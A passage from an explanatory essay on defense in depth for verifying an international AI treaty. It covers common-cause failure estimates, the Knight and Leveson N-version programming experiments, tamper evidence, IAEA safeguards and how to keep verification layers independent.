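The βq term is the chance of a common-cause failure, and the rest is the chance that every layer fails for its own separate reason. Take the earlier example of three layers that each fail 5 percent of the time, where independence made the chance of joint failure 0.000125. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, the result is

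0.1 × 0.05 + 0.045³ = 0.0051

which is about 40 times higher.

| Fraction of failures with a shared cause | Three layers all fail | Six layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 64 million |
| 1% | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 196 | 1 in 200 |

Once a tenth of failures have a shared cause, doubling the number of layers barely reduces the chance that all the layers fail together. Reducing that share from 10 percent to 1 percent makes three layers about eight times less likely to fail together.

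The chance that every layer fails also depends on which layers share a cause of failure. Suppose the three technical layers share one weakness and the three personnel layers share another, and each weakness causes a tenth of the failures in each layer it affects. The chance that all three layers in a group fail is then 0.0051. If the two groups are otherwise independent, the chance that all six layers fail is 0.0051², or about 1 in 38,000. If one weakness affects all six layers, that chance is 1 in 200.

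Nobody has measured β, the fraction of a layer's failures that come from a cause shared with other layers, for AI verification. An estimate based on accidental faults would probably be too low, because a cheating state would look for a weakness that several layers share.

### Separately written programs that failed together

Computer scientists have tested whether separately built systems fail independently. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams each write a program from the same specification, and the computer accepts the majority answer. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains why this method is less certain than using spare hardware. Parts that wear out can fail independently, but software fails because of design faults, and different programmers may make faults that show up at the same time.

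*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work with one another. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million randomly generated inputs and compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

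Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99 percent of the time. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. A statistical test rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

The average program failed on 0.07 percent of the inputs, while groups of three different programs that decided by majority vote failed on an average of 0.004 percent, about 18 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, two out of three would have failed together on about 3 × 0.0007², or 0.00015 percent, of the inputs, nearly 500 times less often than a single program.

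One explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when the researchers asked which parts they had found hardest. Programs could also fail on the same input because of faults that looked unrelated.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading supporter of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They said its development methods were too casual and 200 acceptance tests per program were too few. They also pointed to their own experiment, in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

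In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued against counting identical faults, since different faults can also cause failures at the same time. They found no evidence that the UCLA experiment had tested independence. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence. These programs came from a process much closer to the one the critics recommended.

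But the size of the effect varied. In the NASA experiment, the average program failed on 0.6 percent of the inputs, and voting groups of three failed on 0.02 percent. The groups' rate is roughly twice what would be expected if the programs failed independently, compared with about 27 times in the 1986 experiment. The critics may therefore be right that better methods reduce the problem, but two experiments on different tasks can't establish this. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the assumption of independence failed for the problem they studied.

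Independence is also hard to prove by testing when failures are supposed to be very rare. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must be extremely reliable. Treaty verification has a similar difficulty. To show with 95 percent confidence that three layers fail together no more than once in 8,000 attempts, testers would need about 24,000 realistic simulated violations without one joint failure.

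Two programs written from the same specification have much more in common than an electricity meter and a whistleblower, so the experiments are weak evidence of how often a meter and a whistleblower would fail together. They do apply directly to the verifier's software. A verifier might commission three versions of its analysis program and assume that no error could appear in all of them. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and that people have begun experimenting with them. If one model wrote all three versions, they might well share its mistakes.

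### Why imperfect layers can still help

Extra layers still help when their failures are correlated. Even programs with correlated failures were 18 times more reliable when they voted. Defeating a second layer may also require different skills. A state that knows how to falsify network traffic would still need power engineers to falsify the meter readings and security officers to keep its staff quiet. Each additional group adds cost, delay and people who might reveal the deception. O'Gara and colleagues expect governments to want several layers of defense even if chip monitoring becomes good enough to justify looser export controls.

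A weak check also has more than one chance to detect a violation during a long training run. If it has a 20 percent chance each month, it has a 74 percent chance of detecting the violation at least once in six months, provided the monthly results are independent. But if the owner has found a permanent way around the check, the check will miss the violation every month.

An attack that defeats a layer may still leave traces, such as broken seals or chips that don't match the official registry. Ansari therefore accepts tamper evidence as the standard when the attacker is a state. Baker and colleagues likewise require secure boot to be at least tamper-evident. They treat tamper-proofing, for example a device that erases its keys when opened, as an extra benefit.

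Tamper evidence works best against violations that require opening many machines, because a small random sample would probably include an opened one. The same reasoning applies to finding missing GPUs. This assumes the owner can't influence which machines are sampled or repair the seals convincingly. Tamper evidence does little against a software attack or a factory backdoor, and it makes the technical layers more dependent on site access.

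Tamper-proofing could protect a device between inspections, or after inspectors lose access. But an owner who found a way to open the device without triggering its defenses could repeat the method on every copy, and the verifier would have no reason to suspect it. Using both a seal and an erasing mechanism would be safer than using either alone if they didn't rely on the same sensor.

Nuclear safeguards show how imperfect checks can support one another. The IAEA combines records of nuclear material with inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. It also checks the design of facilities, including during construction, for hidden rooms or pipes. Even so, it has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. This supports including intelligence as a separate layer, but also shows that a mature inspection system can miss violations.

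The comparison with nuclear inspection has limits. The owner of a cluster can switch it from permitted to forbidden work by loading different software, and the work leaves nothing like the traces of nuclear material that inspectors collect. Nuclear inspectors have also had decades to improve their methods. As Ansari points out, the IAEA works with the consent of states and can't shut down their facilities remotely. Chips that block forbidden work would give a verifier a power that the IAEA has never had, and some states would reject a treaty for that reason.

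### Requirements for real defense in depth

Defense in depth means that if one protection fails, others still work. The simplest requirement is that the protections fail for different reasons. For each of the four subgoals, a treaty would need at least two mechanisms with no important dependency in common. To check this, its designers could assume that one dependency has failed, cross out every mechanism that needs it, and see whether the rest still cover every subgoal.

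If the trusted clusters failed, both off-chip layers would lose their tests of declared models, leaving the verifier with the on-chip tests and the personnel layers. If the chip supplier also proved dishonest, only the personnel layers would remain. For hidden clusters, chips that block forbidden work seem to offer separate protection, but older chips lack this feature and someone has to find them first. Baker and colleagues expect that search to rely on satellite images and mostly non-technical methods, so they count this mechanism as only partly redundant.

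Separate organizations should also run the protections. If one agency writes the analysis software, operates the trusted clusters and employs the inspectors, a single infiltrated office could defeat several layers. Different teams could analyze the data from the taps and the sensors, using hardware from different suppliers. Running the same calculation on both sets of hardware might expose a backdoor that only one contained. The teams should also use different methods, because the 1986 experiment suggests that separate teams aren't enough if they all work from one specification.

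Separation increases the risk of theft, because someone could steal a company's models from any additional organization or cluster with access to them. The plan reduces this risk by letting only a small amount of information leave a trusted cluster, such as a pass or fail verdict. A second cluster would need the same protection, and both governments would have to approve it.

Finally, someone has to test the whole system, because testing a single device can show whether an attacker can open a sealed meter, but not whether anyone would notice the secret training run that followed. In a better test, a well-funded team would try to complete an undeclared run by any means, including persuading staff to stay silent. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs first, then attacks by top security researchers or intelligence agencies, and only then mass production.

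Such a test should include the decision to act on an alarm. The figure of 1 in 8,000 for three independent layers holds only if the verifier acts when any one of them detects a violation. If it acts only when two agree, the chance of missing a violation rises to about 1 in 138. But a verifier that acts on every alarm will also act on false ones. If each of six layers gave a false alarm in 1 percent of months, an honest state would face at least one in about 6 percent of months.

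Aircraft designers have faced a similar choice. The Airbus A310's system for moving its wing flaps compares the results of two separately written programs and disconnects if they differ too much, because the crew has backup procedures for landing safely. Under a treaty, the verifier could similarly respond to a single alarm with a step that does little harm if the alarm is false. It might ask for an explanation, then carry out a focused investigation, and demand a temporary pause of the cluster only if doubts remained.
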